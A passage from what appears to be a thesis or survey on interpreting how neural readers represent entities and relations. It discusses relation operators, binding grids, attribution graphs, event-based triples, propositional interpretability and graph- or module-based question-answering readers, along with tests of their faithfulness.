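Rohweder and colleagues mainly asked why some relations have good operators and others do not. In OLMo-3-7B, the operator for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the operator for a person's father only 7.5%. They suspected the difference depends on what the subject's vector already evokes. A country readily evokes its capital, for example, while very few people are known for their father. To test this, they built a readout from the neutral prompt "X is known for", using other subjects of the same type, and recorded how highly it ranked the answer the model gave when asked about the actual relation.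 The readout had no information about the relation, yet across 28 relations its rankings correlated with the operators' faithfulness at 0.74.

This supports the view that linear decodability is a property of the subject's representation more than of the relation, but the evidence has gaps. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In one of these, Qwen3 8B, a much simpler readout predicted faithfulness better (0.79 against 0.66). That readout treats the subject's vector as if it came from the model's last layer. The number of possible answers also matters. An operator for the gender of a name can succeed because there are only two answers to choose from, even though no name is known chiefly for its gender. The experiment is also correlational, so it does not show that the operators use the information the readout finds.

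The readout also predicted poorly which individual facts an operator would get right, partly because of the data. For the actor Barry Sobel, it returned words that fit a rabbi called Henry Sobel, so the vector at the last token of a name can apparently evoke the wrong entity. Scoring only the first token is also a problem. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied was "University", which counts as agreement whichever university the full answer would name.

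### Relations stated in a passage

An operator for recalled facts can give an answer that contradicts the passage. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and started the same sentence a third time. The model almost always repeated the falsehood, giving the true answer in only 2% of cases. When they applied the operator for capitals to the vector at the last "England", the true answer came first in 54% of cases and was among the top three in 71%. The operator could therefore recover "London" from the vector even when the model wrote "Oslo". If the task is to answer from the passage, "Oslo" is correct, and an explanation that relied on the operator would describe a fact the model had stored but did not use.

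Reading therefore needs its own account of relations. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that a model numbers both the entities and the relations in the order in which a passage introduces them. Each fact then has a place in a grid. For "Ann was born in Oslo and lives in Paris. Ben was born in Milan and lives in Rome", the grid would be:

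| | Relation 1 (was born in) | Relation 2 (lives in) |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity 1 (Ann)** | Oslo | Paris |
| **Entity 2 (Ben)** | Milan | Rome |

To look for such a grid, Dai and colleagues took the vectors at words like "Rome" from a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then used a regression method to find the few directions that best predict the two numbers. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the vectors along the first two, words for the same entity lined up one way and words for the same relation the other way.

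Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses the grid by asking a question that does not name the relation. In the example above, it would be "Like Ann to Oslo, Ben to?" Under the proposed mechanism, the model takes the relation number, 1, from "Oslo" and the entity number, 2, from "Ben", combines them at the end of the question, and looks for the word in that cell, "Milan". Shifting the vector at "Oslo" in the question towards relation 2 should therefore make the model favour "Milan" less and "Rome" more. They found such changes in all five subject areas, and also when they shifted the entity number or the combined vector. When they moved the vector of an answer word in the passage across the grid, the model favoured the word most while its vector was in the correct cell. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, whereas disturbing them along random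 directions had little effect.

Word order does not seem to explain all of this. When the researchers kept the first entity's facts in order but shuffled or removed some of the later ones, the grid remained, and a projection fitted to the original texts could still predict the numbers fairly well. The relation numbers also partly reflect meaning. "Works as" and "serves as" produced similar positions, and "hates being" produced a different one.

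The grid is the closest thing in these studies to a triple inside a network, because it keeps the entity, the relation and the answer separate. But it doesn't contain the relation's name, so someone who extracted "entity 2, relation 2, Rome" would still need the passage to learn that relation 2 was "lives in". Dai and colleagues used synthetic passages, some of them paraphrased by another language model. On real documents, they found the signal only where the text resembled their training examples. They don't explain how the model assigns the numbers, how the grid interacts with other ways of finding an answer, or what happens when something changes roles, as Rome would if the next sentence described the city. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found position unreliable in the middle of a list of 20 groups, so a grid based on order may be less reliable in a long article.

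### From Dallas to Austin

Some questions require a model to use the result of one relation as the starting point of another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known work tracing this process. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, "Austin", takes two recalled facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Question B about Ben's cat has the same structure, but its facts come from the passage.

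The team first built a substitute for the part of each layer that processes positions separately. The substitute computes with features, each of which tends to become active for one recognizable thing, such as mentions of Texas. For a single prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. An attribution graph displays these contributions as arrows. After the researchers had grouped similar features by hand, the main part of the graph looked like this:

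```
Dallas                   →  Texas
capital                  →  say a capital
Texas + say a capital    →  say Austin
Dallas                   →  say Austin
```

The last line shows a shortcut. The model seems to associate Dallas with Austin directly as well as through Texas, and it uses both routes together.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had recorded on a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and those for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople". The researchers had to activate features more strongly for places that are not American states, which suggests that these places fit the mechanism less naturally.

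These swaps have the same ambiguity as some of the interventions described earlier. Sacramento is the capital of California, but it is also the answer to the Oakland prompt, so the copied features might have carried the answer itself. This is unlikely because the features called "Texas" respond to many kinds of text about Texas, whether or not it mentions Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute does not reproduce the model exactly, so the graph has to include the difference as unexplained error. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to "Dallas". Each graph describes one prompt, and the team got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small part of the mechanism.

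The graph also contains no triples, only concepts such as "Dallas" and "Texas" and arrows that show how strongly one concept promotes another. A person reading the graph adds the relation "is in" because they know that Dallas is in Texas.

### One sentence as triples

The facts so far, such as capitals, instruments and homes, all fit triples well. Much ordinary text fits them less easily. An example is the sentence "Ben denied that Ann had taken most of the money."

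The sentence does not assert the most obvious triple, (Ann, took, money). A reader that stored it would answer "Who took the money?" with "Ann", although the passage reports only a denial. Adding (Ben, denied, Ann) doesn't help, because nothing connects the denial to the taking. The triple (Ben, denied, "Ann had taken most of the money") is accurate, but its object is an English clause. A program would have to read that clause to find out whom Ben was talking about, and the triples were supposed to explain how a program reads.

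The triple (Ann, took, money) also omits quantity, so it is the same whether she took all of the money, most of it or a few coins. Ben denied that she took most of it, which was true if she took a third. A triple with the object most_of_the_money keeps the words but treats them as the name of a thing. A program can't infer from that name that the amount is more than half, or that Ben's denial is consistent with a smaller theft.

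The structure of events causes a different problem. Suppose the passage adds that Ann took coins from a drawer on Monday and notes from a safe on Friday. The triples could include:

```
(Ann, took_from, drawer)    (Ann, took_on, Monday)
(Ann, took_from, safe)      (Ann, took_on, Friday)
```

All four triples are correct, but they no longer show on which day she opened the safe. This is the binding problem again, this time in the explanation. The triples have no item that stands for the first theft, so nothing links the drawer to Monday.

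### Events as entities

The computational linguist Jerry Hobbs offered a general answer to such difficulties in *Ontological Promiscuity* (1985). Donald Davidson had proposed that sentences about actions refer to events, and Hobbs extended this idea to conditions and anything else a sentence can describe. If take(Ann, m) means that Ann takes the money m, then take′(t, Ann, m) means that t is the event of Ann's taking it. Because t is an entity, other statements can refer to it. The event need not have happened, and a separate predicate, Exist, marks the events that are real.

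In this style, the sentence about Ben breaks up into ten triples, with d for the denial, t for the alleged taking, m for the money and p for the part of it that Ann is supposed to have taken:

```
(d, type, denying)     (d, speaker, Ben)     (d, content, t)
(t, type, taking)      (t, taker, Ann)       (t, thing_taken, p)
(t, before, d)         (p, most_of, m)       (m, type, money)
(d, status, real)
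```

Only the denial has the status "real", so the list does not imply that Ann did anything wrong. Each theft gets its own letter, with its own place and day, which also solves the problem with the drawer and the safe.

The list still isn't quite right. It includes a particular part of the money, p, and has Ben deny only that Ann took p. On that reading, she could have taken a different majority of the notes without contradicting him. Ben meant that no part she took was most of the money, so "p is most of the money" has to be part of what he denied. That requires at least one more entity, for the whole proposition that Ann took some part and that this part was most of the money.

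Hobbs defended this kind of notation because it stays close to English and keeps its logical form simple, but the title of his paper, "Ontological Promiscuity", acknowledges that it lets in a great many kinds of entity. The entities now include a theft that may never have happened, an unspecified part of a sum of money, and a proposition. If almost anything a sentence can describe is an entity, it is hard to say what would count against the claim that a network represents entities and their relations. The binding experiments show that models keep track of people, boxes and cities, but not that a model has a similar code for a denial or for most of a sum of money.

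Most people would also find the explanation harder to read than the original sentence, even though triples appealed to Onishi as a familiar way to represent meaning. Ten words have become ten triples, and anyone who wants to check them has to remember what d, t, p and m stand for.

### Propositions and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should try to recover the propositions a system represents and its attitudes to them. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the attitude, since a system might treat the same proposition as a fact, a goal, a probability or a supposition.

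Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For the sentence about the money, part of such a log might read as follows, with invented numbers:

```
Judge (credence 0.98): Ben denied that Ann had taken most of the money.
Judge (credence 0.50): Ann had taken most of the money.
```

The two lines separate what the passage states from what the reader makes of it. A list of triples normally lacks this distinction, because listing a fact already means the system accepts it. A log in English also keeps "denied" and "most" without special notation. Chalmers would like to add links showing which attitudes led to which others, and the mechanisms behind them, which would bring the log close to a trace.

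Chalmers tries to describe language models' attitudes without assuming that the models have minds. He uses a broader notion of attitude that would apply even to a thermostat, which represents the temperature and has a setting that serves as its goal. He accepts that one could in principle predict a system's behaviour from its arithmetic alone, but thinks such an account would be hard to understand and would leave out the system's reasons.

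Current methods cannot produce a thought log. Chalmers objects that standard probes find only propositions that somebody chose in advance. A probe trained for lives_in(Ben, Rome) will not show that the model also represents Ben as lonely. Training a probe also requires knowing whether the proposition is true, which is easy in a board game or a made-up story and much harder elsewhere. The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues reduce the need to choose each proposition in advance by combining separately detected names and countries, but someone still has to specify the kinds of things to look for.

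Methods that locate a fact by its effects have the same restriction, and Chalmers notes that the facts they find can be fragile. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Whatever the edit changed works in only one direction, whereas the triple (Eiffel Tower, located_in, Rome) can be used to look up either the tower's location or a tower in Rome.

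Features like those in the Dallas graph don't require a list, because training finds them without anyone naming the concepts first. But they mostly correspond to concepts, so the same features for Ben, Ann, denying and taking could be active for both "Ben denied that Ann had taken most of the money" and "Ann denied that Ben had taken most of the money". Chalmers suggests combining such features with a method that detects binding, but thinks there is a long way to go. The binding experiments would need harder texts to test whether a model distinguishes what Ben denied from what happened, because the narrator states each relation as a fact in the passages that Dai and colleagues print.

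## Readers built around entities and relations

Researchers can also build entities and relations into a reader from the start, instead of looking for them after training. Onishi tried this after analysing the Stanford Reader, and several other groups did so around the same time. The structure of such a reader is visible in its design, but it helps to explain an answer only if the trained network uses it as the designers intended.

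### Adding up the mentions

Onishi's reader, the explicit reference transformer, answers questions from WikiHop, a dataset that Johannes Welbl and colleagues built from Wikipedia and the public knowledge base Wikidata. A WikiHop question is a triple with its object missing, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?). Each question comes with an average of about 20 candidate answers and 14 short paragraphs. For this question, one paragraph places the gardens in Mumbai and another places Mumbai in India. Welbl and colleagues chose paragraphs that form a chain from the subject to the answer, though answering a question may not require the whole chain.

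The reader works in four steps:

1. Join the question to each paragraph and run BERT on each pair separately.
2. For each candidate, find its mentions in all the paragraphs and add up the hidden vectors there.
3. Do the same for the subject of the question.
4. Join the two sums and turn them into a score for the candidate.

If c is a candidate and h is the hidden vector at a mention, the score is:

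```
score(c) = θ · f( [ Σ h at mentions of the subject,  Σ h at mentions of c ] )
```

Here f is a layer of learned arithmetic and θ a learned vector. The candidate with the highest score is the answer.

Running BERT on one paragraph at a time saves memory, because attention's memory use grows with the square of the text's length. But BERT then never processes two paragraphs together. The vectors at "Hanging Gardens" and at "India" may each contain information about Mumbai, and only f can combine them. Mumbai is neither the subject nor a candidate, so the sums leave out the vectors at its mentions.

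This reader got 77.4% of the development questions right. A version that scored the candidates in each paragraph separately and took the highest score got 69.4%. Combining the paragraphs therefore raised accuracy by eight points, but the comparison doesn't show that adding up vectors by entity is a particularly good way to combine them.

Longformer-base, a transformer of similar size without this structure, got 75.0%. Its attention is designed for long texts, so it can read the paragraphs together. However, Onishi used a masked version of WikiHop, in which a marker replaces every mention of a candidate, while Longformer read the ordinary names. Onishi points out that Longformer could use what it had learned about those names. But masking also helps a reader by showing which mentions refer to the same candidate. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2018), in *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents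 with Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested another reader on both versions, and it got 70.4% with markers and 65.1% with names. If masking helped Onishi's reader as much, it could account for its whole 2.4-point lead over Longformer.

The larger Longformer reached 81.9% on the test questions with no special treatment of entities. Onishi's reader has no test score because no masked test set is available. People scored 74.1% on the test, perhaps partly because of faults in the data. De Cao and colleagues found questions where the official answer, taken from Wikidata, did not match the Wikipedia text or was more or less specific than the reader's answer, as with "London" and "UK".

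The design shows which positions can contribute to a candidate's score, and a researcher can leave one out and recompute the score. It doesn't show what the vectors at those positions contain. In question B, about the city where the cat's owner lives, the sum for Rome has only one vector, at "Rome". We would still need a probe or an intervention to tell whether that vector contains the fact that Ben lives there.

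### Passing messages between mentions

Entity-GCN, a reader by De Cao and colleagues, represents the paragraphs as a graph in which each mention of a candidate or of the question's subject is a node. An edge connects two mentions if they occur in the same document, if they have the same wording, or if a separate coreference program links them. A fourth type of edge connects all the remaining pairs.

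To run question B through it, let each sentence be a document and write the question as (cat, city_of_owner, ?). If only Paris and Rome are candidates, the graph has three nodes, for the cat and the two cities, and nothing in it favours Rome. Ben is missing for the same reason as Mumbai was. The graph becomes useful if the candidates also include Ann and Ben:

```
Ann — Paris    (same document)
Ben — Rome     (same document)
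He  — cat      (same document)
Ben — He       (coreference)
```

Each node starts with a vector for the mention in its context, combined with the question. In every round, each node then receives messages from its neighbours:

```
u_i     = f_s(h_i) + (1/n_i) Σ_j f_r(h_j)
new h_i = a_i tanh(u_i) + (1 − a_i) h_i
```

The sum covers the n_i neighbours of node i, and f_r depends on the type of edge. The learned gate a_i has values between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the vector changes. After three rounds, the reader scores every mention and picks the candidate with the highest-scoring mention.

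In a toy version, each node has one number, which starts at 1 for the cat and 0 for the others. Messages pass unchanged, and we leave out the gate, tanh and the fourth type of edge.

| Round | cat | He | Ben | Rome | Ann | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.875 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

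Information about the cat reaches Rome in the third round and never reaches Paris. If we delete the edge between "Ben" and "He", Rome also stays at 0. The path from the cat through "He" and Ben to Rome is readable and faithful here, because nothing else in the toy example could have produced the answer.

Unlike triples, the edges don't record relations such as "lives in." A "same document" edge means only that two mentions occur together, so the graph would be identical if the second sentence were "Ben hates Rome." The real reader has to get "lives in" from the vectors that each node starts with, which come from the language model ELMo. De Cao and colleagues did not train ELMo any further.

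One experiment replaced ELMo with word vectors that ignore context, so the reader could not use any of the words between the names. It still answered 59.2% of the ordinary development questions correctly, and 51.2% when the graph was removed too. It could detect that Stockholm and Sweden occurred in the same document, but not that one was described as the capital of the other. When markers replaced the names, it scored about 11%, no better than random guessing. Much of its success therefore came from the names.

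With ELMo restored, the graph made less difference to the ordinary questions. Removing it lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 62.4% on those questions, and from 70.4% to 63.2% on the version with markers. The paper gives larger gaps, but they compare a group of five models with a single one. Connecting every pair of mentions without distinguishing types of edge was little better than having no graph, and letting the network predict its own edges was worse. Removing only the coreference edges barely changed the development score and raised the test score from 66.4% to 67.6%. Question B can't be answered without a coreference edge, but the real reader hardly used edges of that kind. De Cao and colleagues suggest that matching identical names already catches the easy cases and that the coreference program was unreliable on the rest.

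Building a reader around a graph does not by itself explain the reader's answers. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension across Multiple Documents by Reasoning over Heterogeneous Graphs* (2019) describes a similar reader, with nodes for documents as well as mentions, and leaves explicit reasoning paths to future work.

### Questions that need only one step

A path of several steps is a poor explanation if the reader could have answered in one step. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* using HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two that are supposed to be necessary and eight distractors.

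Their own reader ran BERT on each paragraph separately and took the answer from the one that seemed most likely to contain it. It could not combine paragraphs, but its F1 score of 67.1 was close to the 69.8 of the best system in their comparison. For example, one question is about the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to find the reserve, learn that it protects bonobos, and look up their former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can ignore the reserve and return "pygmy chimpanzee".

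People can take the same shortcut. On questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity, they scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two necessary ones. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these questions by hand:

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Needs several steps | 27 |
| Needs one step because the distractors are weak | 35 |
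| Contains more information than a reader needs | 26 |
| Asks for a single fact | 8 |
| Has a wrong or ambiguous official answer | 4 |

Questions that compare two things were harder to answer with a shortcut. For example, the one-paragraph reader did little better than chance on questions about which of two people was born first.

An obvious remedy is to choose better distractors. Min and colleagues picked paragraphs that their reader wrongly predicted would contain the answer, and its score fell to 46.8. Training on such distractors raised the score to 60.1, so the new paragraphs had mostly exposed patterns the reader relied on and that training could replace with others. Min and colleagues also suggest making readers search a much larger collection, but a low score may then mean only that the search failed to find the right paragraph.

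Question B has the same weakness. If the first sentence gave Ann's job instead of her city, Rome would be the only city in the passage, and a reader could answer correctly without knowing who owned the cat.

### Taking the graph away

A reader may not need a graph even when a question requires several steps. In *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?*, Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020) rebuilt a graph-based reader for HotpotQA on top of RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT. The reader's graph connects two entities if they have the same name or occur in the same sentence. The researchers then removed the whole graph component. The table gives F1 scores that jointly measure the answer and the choice of supporting sentences.

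| Treatment of RoBERTa | With graph | Without graph |
|---|---|---|
| Trained further on HotpotQA | 73.9 | 73.8 |
| Left unchanged | 63.8 | 59.8 |

The graph helped only when RoBERTa could not adapt to the task. Shao and colleagues explain this by comparing the graph's attention with a transformer's. In their graph, each entity computes attention weights over its neighbours and takes a weighted sum. If every entity is a neighbour of every other, this becomes ordinary transformer attention, so the edges only specify which connections to ignore, and the network can learn that from examples. With RoBERTa unchanged, attention along the edges scored 61.9 and attention between all entities scored 61.8. Replacing the graph component with two ordinary transformer layers gave 63.8, the same as the full graph component.

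Entity-GCN also kept ELMo fixed, so the graph may have helped there for the same reason. Shao and colleagues also show an example in which RoBERTa's attention connects "Sri Lanka" in one sentence to Julian Bolling in the sentence before. They infer that RoBERTa resolves "He" in the second sentence to Bolling. The example is suggestive but has the usual weakness of attention maps.

The results show that a reader can work without a graph, but they don't show whether a reader that has one relies on it. The graph can help explain the reader's answers only if the reader relies on it. Researchers can test this by changing the graph while keeping the trained reader the same.

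### Corrupting the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, did this with ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts such as (child, at_location, classroom). Their questions test common sense and have no passage, so this is not machine reading, but the models combine text with a graph and offer paths through it as explanations. The researchers trained two models with the original graph, froze them, and altered every edge. The more accurate model, MHGRN, scored as follows:

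| Graph | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, in training or testing | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between edges | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced by the least likely ones | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Edges moved to unrelated entities | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |

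On OpenBookQA, the model did almost as well with ten edges as with the whole graph, and much better than a model that never had a graph. It still scored 66.4% when Raman and colleagues replaced the graph's entire contribution with zeros, so most of its gain didn't depend on having facts from the graph when it answered. Training with the graph may have improved the part of the model that reads the text. Either way, a path through ConceptNet explains very little about these answers.

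Raman and colleagues draw the same conclusion from both datasets, but the evidence from CommonsenseQA is more mixed. Swapping relations at random wiped out the whole gain there, as expected if the model uses them. But in the last row of the table, a program trained to choose unlikely relations while keeping the model's accuracy high preserved a little over half of the gain. This shows that some graphs that look wrong to people still work for the model. However, the program searched for such graphs, so they are not a fair sample of corrupted ones.

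Three people also rated the model's preferred paths for questions it had answered correctly. For a question about what kind of card James chose because he wanted to be more personal, the original graph supplied the sensible path "print, antonym, handwritten", and the corrupted graph supplied "print, not desires, handwritten". Most paths from the original graph were unconvincing, averaging about 0.36 out of 1 for making sense and 0.1 for relevance to the question, although the raters often disagreed. Corrupting the graph lowered the average for making sense to 0.20 on OpenBookQA but hardly changed it on CommonsenseQA.

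### Programs made of modules

Some readers use named steps instead of a graph. *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes a reader that translates each question into a short program. The program's instructions are modules, small neural components with jobs such as finding, filtering, counting or comparing. For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" the program finds the field goals, keeps those from the second quarter, selects the longest, and identifies who kicked it.

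Question B could become:

```
relocate[city, live]( relocate[owner]( find[cat] ) )
```

The program runs from the inside out. Each of these modules outputs attention over the words of the passage, and relocate moves attention from a phrase to whatever the question asks about it. If P(i) is the attention on word i, and R(i, j) is the share that relocate sends from word i to word j, the new attention on word j is Σ_i P(i) R(i, j). With invented numbers, the run might look like this:

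| Module | Output |
|---|---|
| find[cat] | cat 1.0 |
| relocate[owner] | He 0.7, Ben 0.2, Ann 0.1 |
| relocate[city, live] | Rome 0.75, Paris 0.25 |

In the last step, Rome gets 0.8 of the attention on "He", 0.9 of the attention on "Ben" and 0.1 of the attention on "Ann", for a total attention of 0.75. Another module then returns "Rome".

This is much closer to SHRDLU's list of goals than anything in an ordinary transformer, but the modules' names only reflect what the designers intended them to do. The modules work with BERT's vectors, and the vector at any word may contain information from the whole passage. Training could therefore produce a find[cat] that puts all its attention on "Rome" and two relocate modules that leave it there. The program would look the same and return the same answer. McDermott warned in 1976 that procedure names like UNDERSTAND can mislead, and names like "find"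 can mislead in the same way when training determines what a module does.

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested how well modules perform the operations they are named for. They used DROP, a dataset of questions that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and marked the correct output of every module for 215 questions. For each marked phrase, they took the negative logarithm of the attention the module gave it, then summed these values. Lower scores are better. A module that gives the right word 0.7 of its attention scores 0.36, and one that gives it 0.01 scores 4.6.

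A version trained on answers and some programs scored 11.2 on this measure, where lower is better, and its answers had an F1 score of 65.3. The researchers added a training signal that rewarded the modules for finding the numbers and dates that simple rules had picked out as correct. The score on the measure improved to 6.5, and F1 rose slightly to 65.7. The find module also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, although the new signal did not apply to its output.

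The choice of modules also matters. Without a module that selects the largest number, the find module has to locate the longest touchdown itself, rather than all the touchdowns. Another comparison removed a module that could skip the program and extract an answer directly. This improved the measure from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the F1 score from 63.5 to 60.8.

Similar problems occur with images. The program for "All the dogs are black" should count all the dogs, count the black ones, and compare the numbers. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, find[dogs] missed a dog that wasn't black because it was already doing part of the filtering, but the answer was still correct. The most accurate modular system got 71.2% of its answers right, but its modules' outputs matched the human annotations with an F1 score of only 0.11, out of a possible 0.89. Simpler counting, training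 on a related task, and hiding from each module the words meant for other modules raised the F1 score to 0.47, while accuracy fell to 68.7%.

Modules that do their intended jobs can help a reader answer unfamiliar questions, but not in every setting. When Subramanian and colleagues trained readers on DROP questions about maximums and tested them on questions about minimums, the extra training signal raised the F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3. On images, however, the least faithful system tended to handle unfamiliar questions best.

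Subramanian and colleagues measure how well the outputs of modules agree with what people expect, which is not quite the same as whether they faithfully explain the model's steps. Even if find[cat] outputs "cat", the next module has access to the vectors for the whole passage and might produce "He" without using that output. An intervention could test this by replacing "cat" with "Paris" and checking whether the next module's output changes to "Ann".

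### From a neural classifier to editable rules

Another way to build a machine reader that people can understand is to train a network and then convert what it has learned into rules. Tang and Surdeanu (2022), in *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire*, did this for relation extraction, the task of deciding which relation a sentence states between two given entities. They trained two classifiers together, one to mark the words that matter and the other to predict the relation from those words alone.

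In "John's daughter, Emma, likes swimming", the first classifier marks "daughter" and the second predicts that Emma is John's child. A program then builds a rule from the entity types, the marked word, and the shortest grammatical path connecting it to the two names. The rule can apply to any other sentence with the same pattern. Tang and Surdeanu needed only about four to seven hand-written rules per relation to show the network what good explanations look like. For all other examples, the network had to learn which words to mark during training.

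When the neural classifier learned to explain, its accuracy improved considerably on the CoNLL04 dataset and stayed about the same on the larger TACRED. Converting the classifier into rules reduced accuracy somewhat. The new rules still did considerably better than hand-written ones, and Tang and Surdeanu consider the gap between them and the network reasonable.

In return, people can edit the rules. Suppose the method produced a rule that connects a person to a city through "lives" and "in". The rule would also apply to "Ben no longer lives in Rome", because the grammatical path is the same. An expert could add a condition to exclude "no longer" without changing the other rules. Correcting a neural network usually means training it again, which may change its other answers. But a large set of extracted rules can become as hard to predict as XCON's.

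Tang and Surdeanu call the marked words a faithful explanation because the relation classifier uses only those words. This is a stronger guarantee than an attention map gives, but the classifier that marks the words reads the whole sentence, and the marks don't show why it chose "daughter". The rules are a separate model that approximates the network. Their trace explains only the rules' answers, so it doesn't apply where the network answers differently.

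### Graphs extracted from the text

Onishi's thesis also describes a system that builds a graph from scientific articles to help researchers find which manufacturing processes affect a material's properties. The graph has about 2,000 entities, such as "water quenching", "grain distribution" and "creep behavior". A neural network determines whether to connect two entities based on the sentences that mention both.

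Experts had charted only about 100 relationships that could serve as training examples. Onishi therefore used a common shortcut, which treats every sentence that mentions a related pair as if it stated the relation. Some of the resulting labels are wrong. If a database lists Ben as living in Rome, "Ben flew to Rome" would be labeled as stating that he lives there. The edges also don't record how two things are related. But the system can show a sentence behind an edge, such as one about carbon content and toughness, so a user can check the edge.

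A language model can now produce triples with named relations from ordinary text by following written instructions. Systems that build graphs from these triples do not always answer directly from them. In HippoRAG, which Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues published in 2024, a language model extracts triples from a collection of documents, and the system uses the resulting graph to find relevant passages. The model then answers from those passages. The graph can help explain why the system retrieved a passage, but not how the model used it.

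In a stricter design, one model would extract the triples and another would answer from them without seeing the passage. For Ann and Ben, the second model would get only:

```
(Ann, lives_in, Paris)    (Ben, lives_in, Rome)    (Ben, keeps, cat)
```

Suppose the second model answers question B with "Paris". If the first model had written (Ann, keeps, cat), the error would be in extraction, and the second model would have reasoned correctly from a false fact. If the triples are as above, the error is in inference. Someone with the passage and the triples can tell which error occurred, but no one can tell this from an ordinary language model's answer.

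Researchers can separate the two kinds of error over a whole test by replacing the extracted triples with ones that people have checked. Any mistakes that remain are errors of inference. Subramanian and colleagues similarly gave their modules correct programs, so that bad translations of the question would not count against the modules. Errors of inference are likely to increase with the number of steps. Long chains tend to pick up spurious links, which Thayaparan and colleagues call "semantic drift". Errors of extraction include the loss of anything a triple cannot express, such as a denial or "most of the money".

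Both can go unnoticed when only final answers are scored. The second model would correctly answer "Rome" from two false facts, (Ann, lives_in, Rome) and (Ann, keeps, cat).

Altering the triples shows whether the answer depends on them:

| Change | Answer if the model follows the triples |
|---|---|
| None | Rome |
| Ben lives in Oslo instead of Rome | Oslo |
| Ann keeps the cat instead of Ben | Paris |
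| Nobody keeps the cat (triple deleted) | Cannot tell |
| Ann's city deleted | Rome |

Changing a triple is usually a better test than deleting one. After a deletion, the model may guess, and with two cities it would guess "Rome" about half the time. If the triple is instead changed to "Oslo", which occurs nowhere else, the model is very unlikely to give that answer by guessing. If the model can also see the passage, the changed triple contradicts it, and the answer shows which one the model used. The model may also answer from memory when the people and places are real, so invented names are safer.

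A system that passed all these tests would have a faithful and readable trace from the triples to the answer, but not from the passage to the triples. The hardest part of question B is working out that "He" is Ben, and the first model has already done that when it writes (Ben, keeps, cat). That model is an ordinary neural network, so the triple records its conclusion but not how the model reached it.
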